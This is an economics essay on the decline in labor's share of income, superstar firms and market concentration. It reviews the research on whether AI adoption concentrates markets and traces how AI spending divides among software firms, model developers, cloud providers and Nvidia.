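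The method also has a weakness that favors the superstar theory. Suppose 100 small firms each have 0.5 percent of an industry's value added and a labor share of 70 percent, and one giant has the other 50 percent and a labor share of 60 percent. Labor's share of the industry is 65 percent. The giant then automates and its labor share drops to 40 percent, which lowers the industry's to 55 percent even though no customers have switched firms. Because the giant is only one of 101 firms, the simple average falls by just 0.2 points, and the formula assigns the other 9.8 points of the industry's 10-point fall to "reallocation."

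Autor and colleagues tried methods that give large firms more weight and found a bigger role for change inside firms, mostly the largest ones. When they separated out movement between firms in the same narrow industry, it accounted for 7.9 of the 16.1 points that labor lost in manufacturing. That is still the largest single part, but it is about half of the fall rather than nearly all of it. The changing size of industries accounted for another 2.2 points.

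Even that half describes the fall without identifying its cause. Autor and colleagues made two rough calculations of how much of the fall the rise of superstar firms explains, and they call both highly speculative. The first uses their estimates of the link between concentration and labor's share. It implies that rising concentration explains about half of the fall in the ratio of payroll to sales outside finance, but only a tenth of the fall in manufacturing, or a third if the calculation starts in 1997. The second compares the fall in manufacturing with the rise in markups. The share explained ranges from less than a fifth to all of the fall, depending on how markups are estimated.

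### Plants whose labor share falls and recovers

Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, followed individual factories. They found that labor's share of manufacturing fell from 61 percent in 1967 to 41 percent in 2012, while the median factory's labor share rose by more than 3 percentage points. Their findings differ from the picture of a few lasting winners that the term "superstar firms" suggests.

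They distinguish three ways large producers could have caused this. In the "superstar" pattern, plants that always had low labor shares grow, as in the two-firm example. In the "big player" pattern, no plant grows, but the large producer's labor share falls. If the labor share of the firm with 80 percent of value added fell from 70 percent to just under 59, the industry's would again fall from 64 to 55. In the "rising star" pattern, a plant grows while its labor share falls. For example, ten identical plants might each have a labor share of 64 percent. If one grows from a tenth to three-tenths of the industry's value added and its labor share drops to 34 percent, the industry's labor share again falls to 55.

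The factories fit the rising-star pattern. Kehrig and Vincent found that close to 60 percent of the plants in the lowest fifth of their industry by labor share leave that group within five years. A typical plant's labor share drops over five years and then recovers almost completely over the next five, so they call these plants "shooting stars."

The plants don't pay lower wages than their competitors, which is evidence against employers' power over wages as the explanation. They have much higher sales per worker and charge higher prices for comparable products. A plant with better machines would normally have lower costs and lower prices. Kehrig and Vincent therefore think that demand explains much of the pattern, such as when a brand becomes fashionable or a new product sells well. They also found that these plants spend more on advertising.

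If that is right, high profits in manufacturing moved from one producer to another more than the word "superstar" implies. But the leading companies may not have changed often, since a company can remain the largest in its industry while its labor share falls and recovers.

### Automation that only large firms can afford

The typical firm's labor share has risen, but automation could still explain the fall in the overall share. *Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) shows that cheaper machines need not lower labor's share at every firm, because automating a task has a fixed cost.

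Suppose a car maker would have to spend the equivalent of $5 million a year on engineers to program welding robots and rearrange the plant around them, and the robots would save $50 a car. A company that makes 400,000 cars a year would save $20 million, so it installs the robots. One that makes 50,000 would save only $2.5 million, so it keeps its welders. Labor's share falls at the large company but can rise at the small one. If capital and labor are poor substitutes in the tasks the small company hasn't automated, it spends less on capital as equipment gets cheaper.

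Large firms do automate more. In a survey of 300,000 American firms covering 2016 to 2018, the largest 1 percent in an industry were 1.7 times as likely to use automation technology as firms somewhat above the middle, and three times as likely to use robots. Hubmer and Restrepo also estimated that at the largest listed manufacturers, one percent more capital raised output by 0.11 percent in the 1960s and 1970s and by 0.31 percent after 2000. For the largest listed firms outside manufacturing, the estimate rose from 0.09 to 0.17 percent.

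They then built a model of the economy from 1982 to 2012 with two forces, cheaper capital and a wider market that lets the best firms reach more customers. In manufacturing, cheaper capital explains most of the fall in labor's share and nearly all of the rise in concentration. In retail, the wider market explains 90 percent of the rise in concentration but only 20 percent of the fall in labor's share. They chose the size of each force to match the fall in labor's share, so that match is weak evidence for the model. Better evidence is that the model also reproduces facts they did not fit it to, including the steady or rising labor share of the median manufacturer.

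A large firm's low labor share can come from a high markup or from heavy use of machinery. Autor and colleagues found that the average markup in manufacturing, weighted by size, rose from about 1.2 to 1.8 by one method. Hubmer and Restrepo allowed large firms to use different technology from small ones and found no rise in the manufacturing markup. If they are right, manufacturing sales became concentrated in a few firms but economic profit did not. That is hard to reconcile with the higher prices Kehrig and Vincent found, which suggest that some producers with low labor shares did earn more profit, at least for a while. Outside manufacturing, Hubmer and Restrepo agree that sales moved toward firms with high markups and that this lowered labor's share by 6 percent.

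### Telling efficiency from market power

Rising concentration can mean that competition became tougher or weaker. Covarrubias and colleagues show why with a simple model of entry. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on a product, and each seller needs $2 million a year to recover its start-up and fixed costs. If sellers keep 20 cents of each dollar after paying marginal cost, the market has room for ten of them. A price war that cuts the margin to 10 cents leaves room for only five. So does a new licensing rule that raises each seller's start-up and fixed costs to $4 million a year while the margin stays at 20 cents. Either way, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. But after the price war, prices are 11 percent lower and people buy more, while the licensing rule leaves customers with fewer sellers and the same price as before.

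Economists therefore look at what happens alongside concentration. The table sets out the main tests and what Covarrubias and colleagues found.

| | If efficient firms are winning | If barriers protect the leaders | 1990s | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in concentrating industries | Fall | Rise | Fell slightly | Rose |
| Productivity in those industries | Rises | Falls | Rose | Flat |
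| Leaders' investment | Rises | Falls | High | Low relative to profit |
| Entry and exit | Weak firms leave | Few firms enter or leave | Newcomers followed high valuations | They mostly stopped |
| Time at the top | Shorter if customers are choosier, longer if scale matters | Longer | 40 percent chance of leaving the top four within five years, at the peak | 25 percent |

Prices provide the most direct test. Before 2002, changes in concentration were almost unrelated to prices. Since then, a 10 percent rise in the four largest firms' market share has been associated with prices about 1.6 percent higher than expected from the industry's productivity and wages.

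The two groups disagree about productivity. Autor and colleagues found faster growth in patents, output per worker and overall efficiency in the industries that became more concentrated. Covarrubias and colleagues object that part of this link is automatic. If a firm with 30 percent of an industry's output has a very good year and produces 20 percent more with the same staff, while other firms' output stays the same, the industry's output rises by 6 percent and the firm's share rises to 34 percent. Productivity and concentration rise together, although concentration didn't cause the productivity gain. This problem is smaller in broadly defined industries, where one firm's luck matters less. In those industries, the link was positive before 2000 and roughly zero afterwards, though a weak positive link remains possible because the later period has only 141 observations.

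Investment fits the weakened-competition reading better. The leading firms, which together make up the top third of an industry's market value, spent 59 cents on equipment and research for each dollar of operating profit between 1980 and 1995, but 43 cents between 1996 and 2017. The smallest firms' spending fell less, from 60 cents to 52. *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* (Philippon 2019) reports that after-tax profits rose from an average of 7 percent of value added between 1970 and 2002 to 10 percent since then, while firms cut their reinvestment from about 30 cents of each dollar of profit to 20. Competition seems to raise investment. When the United States made low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, the leading manufacturers in the most exposed industries invested more.

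The largest firms also stay at the top longer. According to Autor and colleagues, 66 percent of the 500 largest listed American companies by sales in 2000 had been in the group five years earlier, compared with 82 percent in 2015. Efficiency could still explain this if large firms have a scale advantage that rivals can't match. But Covarrubias and colleagues estimated that returns to scale barely changed, from 0.78 before 2000 to 0.80 after.

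Comparing the United States with Europe should help separate the effects of technology from those of antitrust policy, because European firms have access to the same technology and European antitrust authorities have been stricter. Autor and colleagues argue that concentration rose and labor's share fell in Europe too, so American antitrust policy can't be the main cause. Covarrubias and colleagues reply that profits, concentration and labor's share in Europe have been roughly stable since 2000. The dispute is partly about data. Bajgar and colleagues, who included private firms, found that the eight largest business groups' share of the average industry rose from 21.5 to 25.1 percent in Europe and from 30.3 to 38.4 percent in North America. The increase in percentage points was more than twice as large in North America, which is consistent with a common technological cause and an additional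 American one.

The timing fits weakened competition better than efficiency. The evidence for efficiency is strongest in the 1990s, when labor's share of the national economy was fairly steady, and weakest after 2000, when that share fell. Manufacturing is an exception, because more than 10 points of its 16-point fall came before 1997. The firm-level data fit efficiency better. If weaker competition had let firms in general raise their prices, the typical firm's labor share should have fallen, and it didn't. Barriers that protect only the leading firms would fit both the timing and the firm-level data.

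The two readings can also be true of the same company at different times, if it wins customers by being better and then keeps them because rivals can't catch up. Autor and colleagues found a hint of this in patents. Concentration rose more in industries where inventors had become slower to cite new patents, a sign that ideas were spreading more slowly. Industries also differ. Covarrubias and colleagues count retail between 1990 and 2005 as a clear case of efficient concentration, and telecommunications, banking and airlines as cases of barriers.

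### National chains and local markets

Most people choose among the restaurants and hospitals near their home, so national market shares can be misleading in such industries. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one independent diner. The national concentration index is 1,000 and the index in each town is 10,000. A chain then opens a branch in every town and wins 40 percent of the customers in each. The national index rises to 1,960, even though every diner now has a competitor and the index in each town has fallen to 5,200.

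Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, argue that this happened across American service industries between 1977 and 2013. The top tenth of firms in an industry grew mainly by opening in new cities, and their average workplace became smaller. Their share of employment rose most in small and mid-sized cities and did not change in the very largest. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found that the largest firms contributed to the decline in local concentration, since the decline is smaller without the top firm in each industry.

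Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg attribute the expansion to technology with a high fixed cost that makes every branch cheaper to run. The Cheesecake Factory, a restaurant chain, develops its recipes in one central kitchen in California and uses software to plan staffing and food purchases for each restaurant. From 2003 to 2018 it grew from 61 restaurants to 214, and its headquarters staff grew from 140 to 450. Employment in headquarters and research grew fastest in the industries where firms expanded into the most places. Official price statistics cover shops that already exist, so they leave out the gain to customers when a better one opens. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg estimate that growth of 0.5 percent a year was left out of the national figures for this reason, and 1.2 percent a year in the smallest cities.

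This is the best evidence for the efficiency reading, but Covarrubias and colleagues call the findings on local concentration controversial. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg could not estimate markups, and their model assumes that each firm's markup never changes, so they can't tell whether the chains raised prices after local rivals closed. The argument also applies only where customers buy locally. For products that a company can sell anywhere over the internet, such as access to an AI model, the relevant market is national or global.

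### Winners that bought their technology

Most of the sales in these studies belong to companies that use technology to sell groceries, meals, hospital care or manufactured goods. Steward Health Care, another of Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's examples, grew from six hospitals in 2010 to 38 by 2019 after putting all of them on a common medical-records system, using software from another company, Meditech. A car maker that automates its welding likewise usually buys the robots and pays engineers to fit them into its plant. But Google and Facebook, which Autor and colleagues name among their superstars, built the technology they earn money from, and Walmart invested heavily in its own systems for tracking stock.

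Economic Census data don't show who wrote a firm's software, so nobody can use them to count how many of the winners bought their technology and how many built it. But the data are weighted heavily toward retail, wholesale and manufacturing, so they mainly cover firms whose position resembles that of AI adopters. For adopters, the lesson from Hubmer and Restrepo is that the size of the fixed cost matters. If using AI well requires an expensive reorganization of a company's work, the largest adopters will probably gain customers from the rest. If a ten-person firm can use the same model for a monthly fee with little preparation, that advantage shrinks. Neither outcome shows what the AI developer earns. Any money Meditech made from Steward's growth would appear in the software industry's figures, not in the hospital industry's labor share.

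## Checking what AI has done so far in the firms that use it

Most studies of superstar firms use data that end before 2018, when companies could not yet subscribe to a capable language model. With newer data, economists can study AI directly. If AI is moving income from workers to a few large firms, then in the industries that adopted it most, the largest firms should have gained more market share, markups should have risen more, and labor shares should have fallen more than in other industries. These changes should also have come after the industries adopted AI.

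No official series records how much AI each American company has used since 2010. Economists have instead counted the people companies hire to work on it.

### The first wave favored large firms

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured AI investment by the share of a company's employees with AI skills. They used 180 million job postings and the job histories of 535 million people to compare listed American companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. When one company's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation (a typical gap between companies) more than another's, its sales grew by an additional 19.5 percent and its employment by an additional 18.1 percent over the eight years.

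The companies that invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and their extra growth came two to three years after the investment. This is evidence against the possibility that they hired AI specialists only because they were thriving and hiring more of everyone. Babina and colleagues also looked at companies that had long recruited from universities strong in AI research. Those companies could hire AI graduates more easily once the field took off, for reasons unrelated to how well their business was doing, and they grew faster too.

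The growth came from new products, as measured by trademarks and product patents. Sales per worker did not change, operating costs rose about as much as sales, and markups stayed the same. A company with 1,000 employees and sales of $300 million might have grown to 1,181 employees and sales of $358.5 million. Unless pay per worker changed a lot, payroll took about the same share of sales as before, which is not what we would expect if machines had replaced staff.

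Companies that invested in AI gained much more if they were already large. In an industry whose AI staff grew by one standard deviation more, the top firm's market share rose by an extra 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. Sales became somewhat more concentrated, but the companies that invested did not raise their prices relative to cost. If large firms had lower labor shares to begin with, a shift in sales toward them could still have lowered the industry's labor share, but Babina and colleagues did not measure this effect.

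### A link that faded after 2019

Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) extended the comparison to 2025 in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a working paper they label an incomplete draft. They measured the share of each company's job postings that ask for AI skills by searching nearly all online postings in the United States for keywords, including a list for generative AI that they drew up with ChatGPT. AI postings rose from about 0.5 percent of the total in 2010 to 2.6 percent in 2025, and the rise sped up after 2023.

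They matched the postings to listed companies and grouped the companies into narrow industries with at least five firms each. The table shows how much more an industry changed when its AI hiring grew one standard deviation more than another's. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Extra change in the industry | 2010–2018 | Range | 2019–2025 | Range |
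|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales, points | 8.1 | 4.4 to 11.8 | 0.1 | −2.7 to 2.9 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 30% | 19% to 42% | 0.6% | −7% to 9% |
| Average markup | 5% | −1% to 12% | 4% | 1% to 8% |

In the first period, if the largest firm's share of sales stayed at 30 percent in an ordinary industry, it would have risen from 30 to 38 percent in an industry with more AI hiring. This difference disappeared in the second period, although AI hiring was growing faster. The link with markups held in both periods, at about 4 percent in the second.

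Firooz and colleagues see their first-period result as confirming the earlier study, but 8 points is roughly four to six times what Babina and colleagues found. The two studies measure AI hiring differently, and one covers 88 industries while the other covers 275, so their standard deviations aren't strictly comparable. The second-period range of −2.7 to 2.9 points rules out another 8-point effect, but not one of 1.4 to 2.2 points. AI may therefore still be helping the largest firms about as much as Babina and colleagues estimated it did before 2018.

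The link with markups is also weaker evidence of pricing power than it looks. Firooz and colleagues measure markups as De Loecker and colleagues did, so moving costs to overhead raises the measured markup. AI seems likely to cause this kind of shift. If a company with sales of $100 and a cost of goods of $60 replaces some customer-service staff with software and engineers, and this moves $2.45 from cost of goods to overhead, its measured markup rises by 4 percent.

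### What job postings and listed companies leave out

Before 2019, using AI usually meant hiring specialists, so job postings were a fair guide to which firms used it. They have become a worse guide now that firms can buy AI ready-made. A dental practice can pay a monthly fee for an AI receptionist, for example, without advertising a job. A noisier measure of adoption weakens any link researchers find, so the link between AI adoption and concentration may have faded partly because the measure got worse.

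Firooz and colleagues note that 17.5 percent of firms had posted an AI job by early 2026, close to the 18 percent of businesses that reported using AI in a Census Bureau survey. The match is only mildly reassuring, because the first figure counts every firm that posted such a job at any time in sixteen years and the second counts current users. The two groups could have few firms in common.

A second limitation is that the sample covers only listed companies. Market shares here are shares of those companies' sales, so they do not change if small private firms take the same percentage of sales from every listed company. Yet small firms catching up is the main reason Firooz and colleagues give for why the link with concentration faded, and the sample leaves out most small firms.

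Comparing industries also misses changes that all industries share. If AI raised markups by 3 percent everywhere, the estimated link between AI hiring and markups would be zero. If customers moved from industries without AI to industries with it, the comparison would show a large gap even if the national average did not change. Neither study tested the link between AI and labor's share of value added, which is the most direct of the three tests.

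### Two channels and a turning point

Firooz and colleagues built a model to explain why concentration might first rise and then fall. In the model, a firm must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. In an example with invented numbers, a retail chain with costs of $100 million a year competes with ten shops whose costs are $10 million each. Reorganizing a business around AI costs $1 million a year.

At first AI saves 3 percent of other costs. The chain saves $3 million and adopts it, while a shop would save only $300,000 and does not. When AI gets cheaper and the saving doubles to 6 percent, the shops still don't adopt it, but the chain can undercut them by more and its market share grows. Firooz and colleagues call this the AI-usage channel. When the saving reaches 12 percent, a shop can save $1.2 million, so the shops adopt AI and win back some customers, which is the AI-adoption channel. Concentration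 rises until the AI-adoption channel becomes the stronger of the two, and then it falls.

In the model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. Since 18 percent of American businesses already used it by the winter of 2025–26, Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as AI spreads. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the rate had reached about a quarter by December 2026.

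That forecast is fragile. In the version of the model that Firooz and colleagues matched to American data, 15.2 percent of firms use AI, which is almost exactly where concentration peaks. A modest change in the assumptions could move the peak to 25 or 30 percent, in which case concentration would still be rising today. Many of those assumptions have little evidence behind them. For example, Firooz and colleagues used the price of graphics chips to infer how well AI substitutes for workers without AI skills. The share of firms using AI also depends on how adoption is defined. In a survey of senior executives in four countries, about 70 percent said their firms actively used AI. Finally, the model compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it leaves out the years in which firms are still learning to use the technology.

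Large firms in the model have customers who are less sensitive to price, so when AI lowers their costs, they keep part of the saving. If AI spreads because it gets cheaper, the average markup keeps rising even while concentration falls. If AI spreads because it gets easier to adopt, the average markup rises and then falls as smaller firms with lower markups gain customers. Since measured markups kept rising alongside AI hiring, Firooz and colleagues conclude that AI has spread mainly because it got cheaper. If so, adopters' profits could keep growing while sales become less concentrated.

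The model can't show whether AI developers end up with the gains, because it assumes that new developers enter until their profits just cover the cost of entry. This rules out lasting economic profit for them.

A change in the technology could also explain why the link faded. Firooz and colleagues cite work by Roxana Mihet, Kumar Rishabh and Orlando Gomes, who found that cheaper cloud computing mainly helped large firms with a lot of data, whereas advances in language models helped smaller firms that had used little AI. A firm needs years of its own records to predict which customers will cancel, but it can use a language model to draft contracts on the first day. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) says AI could also help newcomers by letting small teams do work that used to need large expert staffs and by making it easier for customers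 to compare sellers. It adds that integration costs and limited access to data may still hold small firms back.

### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

Job postings don't show whether a company uses AI, for example to run its warehouses, or sells it. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, made that distinction in *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), using several sets of data on individual firms. Firms that adopted older, non-generative AI did not gain significantly more market power, but firms that patented AI inventions raised their markups faster, particularly in information and communications technology, where AI is the product being sold. Sales were also more concentrated where AI invention was more concentrated.

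This fits with Babina and colleagues, who left out technology companies and found no change in markups. It also suggests a reason for the 4 percent markup result of Firooz and colleagues. If the companies that post the most AI jobs are the ones building AI products, that result may reflect companies that build AI more than companies that use it. But patents identify inventive companies in general, which may have higher markups for other reasons. For generative AI, the OECD study has evidence only on which firms are exposed to it, and that evidence points to openings for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that were already capable.

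*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives the best picture of current users, based on the Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. The 18 percent of firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers, so the average user had about twice as many employees as the average non-user. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

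More than half of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, usually sales and marketing, strategy or IT. Two-thirds used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2 percent reported cutting jobs. But employment tended to fall in firms that had built AI into their functions and invested in their operations to support it. After accounting for these two factors, Bonney and colleagues found no such tendency in firms whose staff used AI for tasks such as writing and searching.

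In the first wave, companies that invested more in AI hired more people. The Census Bureau found the opposite among firms that use AI most deeply. One would expect this if generative AI takes over tasks and earlier AI mostly helped design products. But the Census Bureau result is a correlation from one survey, and a firm in trouble may both cut staff and turn to AI to save money.

### AI and the record low labor share

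Most of the long fall in labor's share of income came too early for AI to have caused it. The share has been mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to Phillips, and in 2010 employers asked for AI skills in only about one job posting in 200.

The latest drop is a better candidate for an effect of AI. Labor's share fell from 55.3 percent at the start of 2025 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised those figures. The share of firms using AI climbed quickly over the same period, but many other things also happened, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the drop.

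Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the record low in labor's share largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and slower hiring after companies overhired following the pandemic (Roytburg, 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). Inflation also played a part. Pay rose 2.6 percent in the second quarter, but higher oil prices left it flat or slightly down in real terms. Daco does expect AI to concentrate gains in large firms at first, as he says railroads and the internet did, and he doesn't regard 50 percent as a floor for labor's share.

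Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor, also said the decline had been particularly steep over the past year. He listed technology, concentrated industries and weaker bargaining power as the three explanations in the research, without saying how much of the fall each explained, EconoTimes reports. On jobs, Sarah Dong, an economist at Goldman Sachs, wrote that AI's effect on the labor market had become "increasingly visible in recent months," according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. An October memo from the bank described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services as well as technology.

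In the Census Bureau survey, firms whose workers use AI, whether or not management has adopted it, employ 41 percent of workers. Suppose these firms produce 40 percent of business output. If they caused the entire 2.5-point fall in labor's share, their own labor share must have dropped by 2.5/0.4, or a little over six points. From a starting share of 55.3 percent, that means paying workers 11 percent less per dollar of output within 15 months. A drop that large is very hard to reconcile with a survey in which 2 percent of firms reported cutting jobs, or with the four-country survey, in which executives said AI had not yet had a meaningful effect on productivity or employment. Both surveys date from the turn of the year, and the effect may have grown since. AI might plausibly account for a few tenths of a point of the fall by now, but not for most of it.

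AI could also lower labor's share without replacing any workers. Roytburg reports that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Importing a server doesn't add to GDP, but the output from running it does, and nearly all of that income goes to the server's owner. If servers lose 20 percent of their value each year and investors require an 8 percent return, a year of purchases at that pace has to earn $126 billion annually. The business sector produces roughly $24 trillion, so if the servers add $126 billion and workers get none of it, labor's share falls by almost 0.3 points. The $126 billion would only cover the cost of capital, so none of it would be economic profit.

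### Why job losses don't settle the matter

Most of the evidence that AI is hurting workers concerns jobs, particularly those of young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement. The Banque de France, the French central bank, reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible drop in total headcount.

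A firm's job cuts and a fall in its labor share can each happen without the other. Suppose a consulting firm has value added of $10 million and pays its 100 employees a total of $6 million. Ten of them are junior analysts who earn $40,000 each. An AI service that could do the analysts' work costs $100,000 a year, which the firm would subtract from its value added as a purchased input.

| What happens | Jobs lost | Pay | Value added | Labor share |
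|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | $6.0m | $10.0m | 60.0% |
| The firm loses a client and lets the analysts go | 10 | $5.6m | $9.33m | 60.0% |
| AI replaces the analysts | 10 | $5.6m | $9.9m | 56.6% |
| AI replaces them and rivals force prices down by the saving | 10 | $5.6m | $9.6m | 58.3% |
| AI replaces them and the remaining staff get the saving as raises | 10 | $5.9m | $9.9m | 59.6% |
| Nobody leaves, and AI raises output by 10 percent | 0 | $6.0m | $10.9m | 55.0% |

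Losing the same ten jobs can lower labor's share by anywhere from zero to 3.4 points. The share falls most when no one loses a job, because the firm produces more and pay doesn't rise with output. The table also covers only the firm. If the analysts find work elsewhere at the same pay, their wages still count in the national total.

The job losses so far are also small compared with the movements in labor's share. Companies have blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts since May 2023, according to Goldman Sachs. If each job paid $100,000 and nobody who lost one ever worked again, the lost pay would be $20.8 billion a year. One percentage point of labor's share was worth $185 billion in 2019, so the cuts come to about a tenth of a point. Lichtenberg weighs the layoffs against the 319,000 jobs that, by the bank's count, data center construction added during the same boom.

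Layoff counts leave out the people companies never hired, and that is where the studies of young workers find the effect. But young people earn a small part of all wages. If 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs would otherwise earn 1 percent of the nation's pay, a 19 percent shortfall in their employment lowers labor's share by about another tenth of a point. A graduate who can't find a first job may be hurt for years, but the loss would barely change national pay statistics. To find out whether AI lowers labor's share inside the firms that use it, economists would need payroll and value added for the same firms before and after adoption. The Economic Census does not collect value added in service industries such as information and finance, where AI use is common.

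## Following the profits through the AI industry

Economists can't yet see how AI affects the labor share of the firms that use it, but they can follow the money those firms spend on AI, because several of the companies that receive the money publish accounts. Suppose an insurance office pays $100 for a service that drafts letters to its customers. The software company that sells the service keeps $40 and pays an AI developer $60 to use its model. The developer rents computing power ("compute") from a cloud company. The cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, which designs them and pays other firms to make them.

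Some of the proportions in the table come from real accounts, and the rest of its figures are invented. Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic lost about 3 cents on each dollar that quarter. Nvidia spends about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue on making its products and keeps 56 cents as net income.

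| Company | Receives | Pays to suppliers | Keeps | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | $100 | $60 | $40 | $5 |
| AI developer | $60 | $35 | $25 | −$2 |
| Cloud company | $35 | $20 | $15 | $7 |
| Chip designer | $20 | $5 | $15 | $11 |

The four companies receive $215 between them, but the insurance office spent only $100, because adding up the revenues of AI companies in different layers counts the same dollar several times. The amounts the four companies keep, plus the $5 that goes to chip manufacturers, add up to $100.

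The $20 for chips is one year's share of the cost of equipment that the cloud company bought earlier, so the chip designer booked its profit long before the insurance office paid for anything. The table assumes that all the chips come from Nvidia. Anthropic also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's own chips, and for that work the chip designer's $11 would go to the cloud company.

These are averages, and an additional dollar of revenue would be split differently. Much of a developer's compute goes to research and training, which do not grow when one more customer signs up. If half of the developer's $35 pays for research, serving the insurance office costs only $17.50, and the developer's markup is 60/17.50, or about 3.4, even though it still loses $2 overall.

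### What customers gain beyond the price

A customer's gain from a purchase is the most it would have paid minus what it did pay. Nobody observes that maximum directly, but the cost of the best alternative is often a fair substitute. Harbor Lock's $60,000 model replaced office staff who cost $200,000, so the company and its customers together gained $140,000. If the staff find other work worth as much, the country gains $150,000, the value of their time minus $50,000 of computing. The developer receives $10,000 of that, or about 7 percent.

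Price cuts allow a second estimate of what customers gain. Suppose a law firm uses a model to write 100 million words a month at $10 per million, and the price falls to $2. The firm now generates 400 million words a month, mostly summaries it would not have paid for at the old price, and its bill drops from $1,000 to $800. The firm gains at least $800 a month, the saving on the original 100 million words. It gains at most $3,200, the figure if all 400 million words had been worth $10 per million to it. The actual gain is perhaps around $2,000, while the developer's revenue falls by $200.

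Anthropic disclosed that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If that figure is the price change multiplied by third-quarter usage, it is an upper estimate of what customers gained from the cuts, since some would have used less at the old prices. It leaves out any gain from improvements in the models. The $600 million is slightly more than the company's $567 million operating loss for the quarter.

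Labor's share of income doesn't include this gain, because it measures how income is divided, not what that income can buy. A clerk whose wages stagnate while legal advice becomes almost free may be better off even though labor's share has fallen.

### Nvidia's profit

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Both figures had about doubled from a year earlier. Nvidia attributed $107.6 billion of the revenue to data centers. Of that, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

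Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8 percent means it sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. High margins can pay for fixed costs, as they do at many software companies, but Nvidia's fixed costs are small compared with its sales. For the following quarter it forecast revenue of about $130 billion, a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent and operating expenses of about $11 billion. That would leave around $82 billion, or 63 percent of sales, before tax.

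Most of Nvidia's earnings are economic profit, meaning profit beyond a normal return on capital, and they are the clearest case of it in the AI industry. At the third quarter's pace, the company earns $261 billion a year. For that to be a normal 10 percent return, its owners would need to have $2.6 trillion invested in the business, and they have far less because Nvidia pays other companies to manufacture its chips.

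How long Nvidia's high profits last depends on whether its customers find substitutes. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic spent years building software that moves its work between four chip families (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Nvidia is also counting on continued demand. Its commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

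### The developers' accounts

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares. The table combines its first-half figures with the third-quarter results it added a week later. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
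| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, as Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. It then made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two main reasons. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

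The headlines mostly focused on a much larger number, the net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of the loss came from an increase in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $10 million through a note that converts into a million shares worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $40, the note is worth $40 million, and the company has to record a $30 million loss even though it has paid out no cash. The loss is large because investors became more optimistic about the company, so it doesn't show whether selling access to AI models is profitable.

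Anthropic also publishes a higher figure, an "adjusted" operating income, which was $2.5 billion in the third quarter. It leaves out the donation charges and about $1 billion of pay in shares. Pay in shares is still pay for work, so a measure of how income divides between workers and owners should deduct it. Leaving out only the donations gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. If compute bought at short notice cost 25 percent more than compute under long contracts, avoiding the extra cost would have added another $1 billion to profit.

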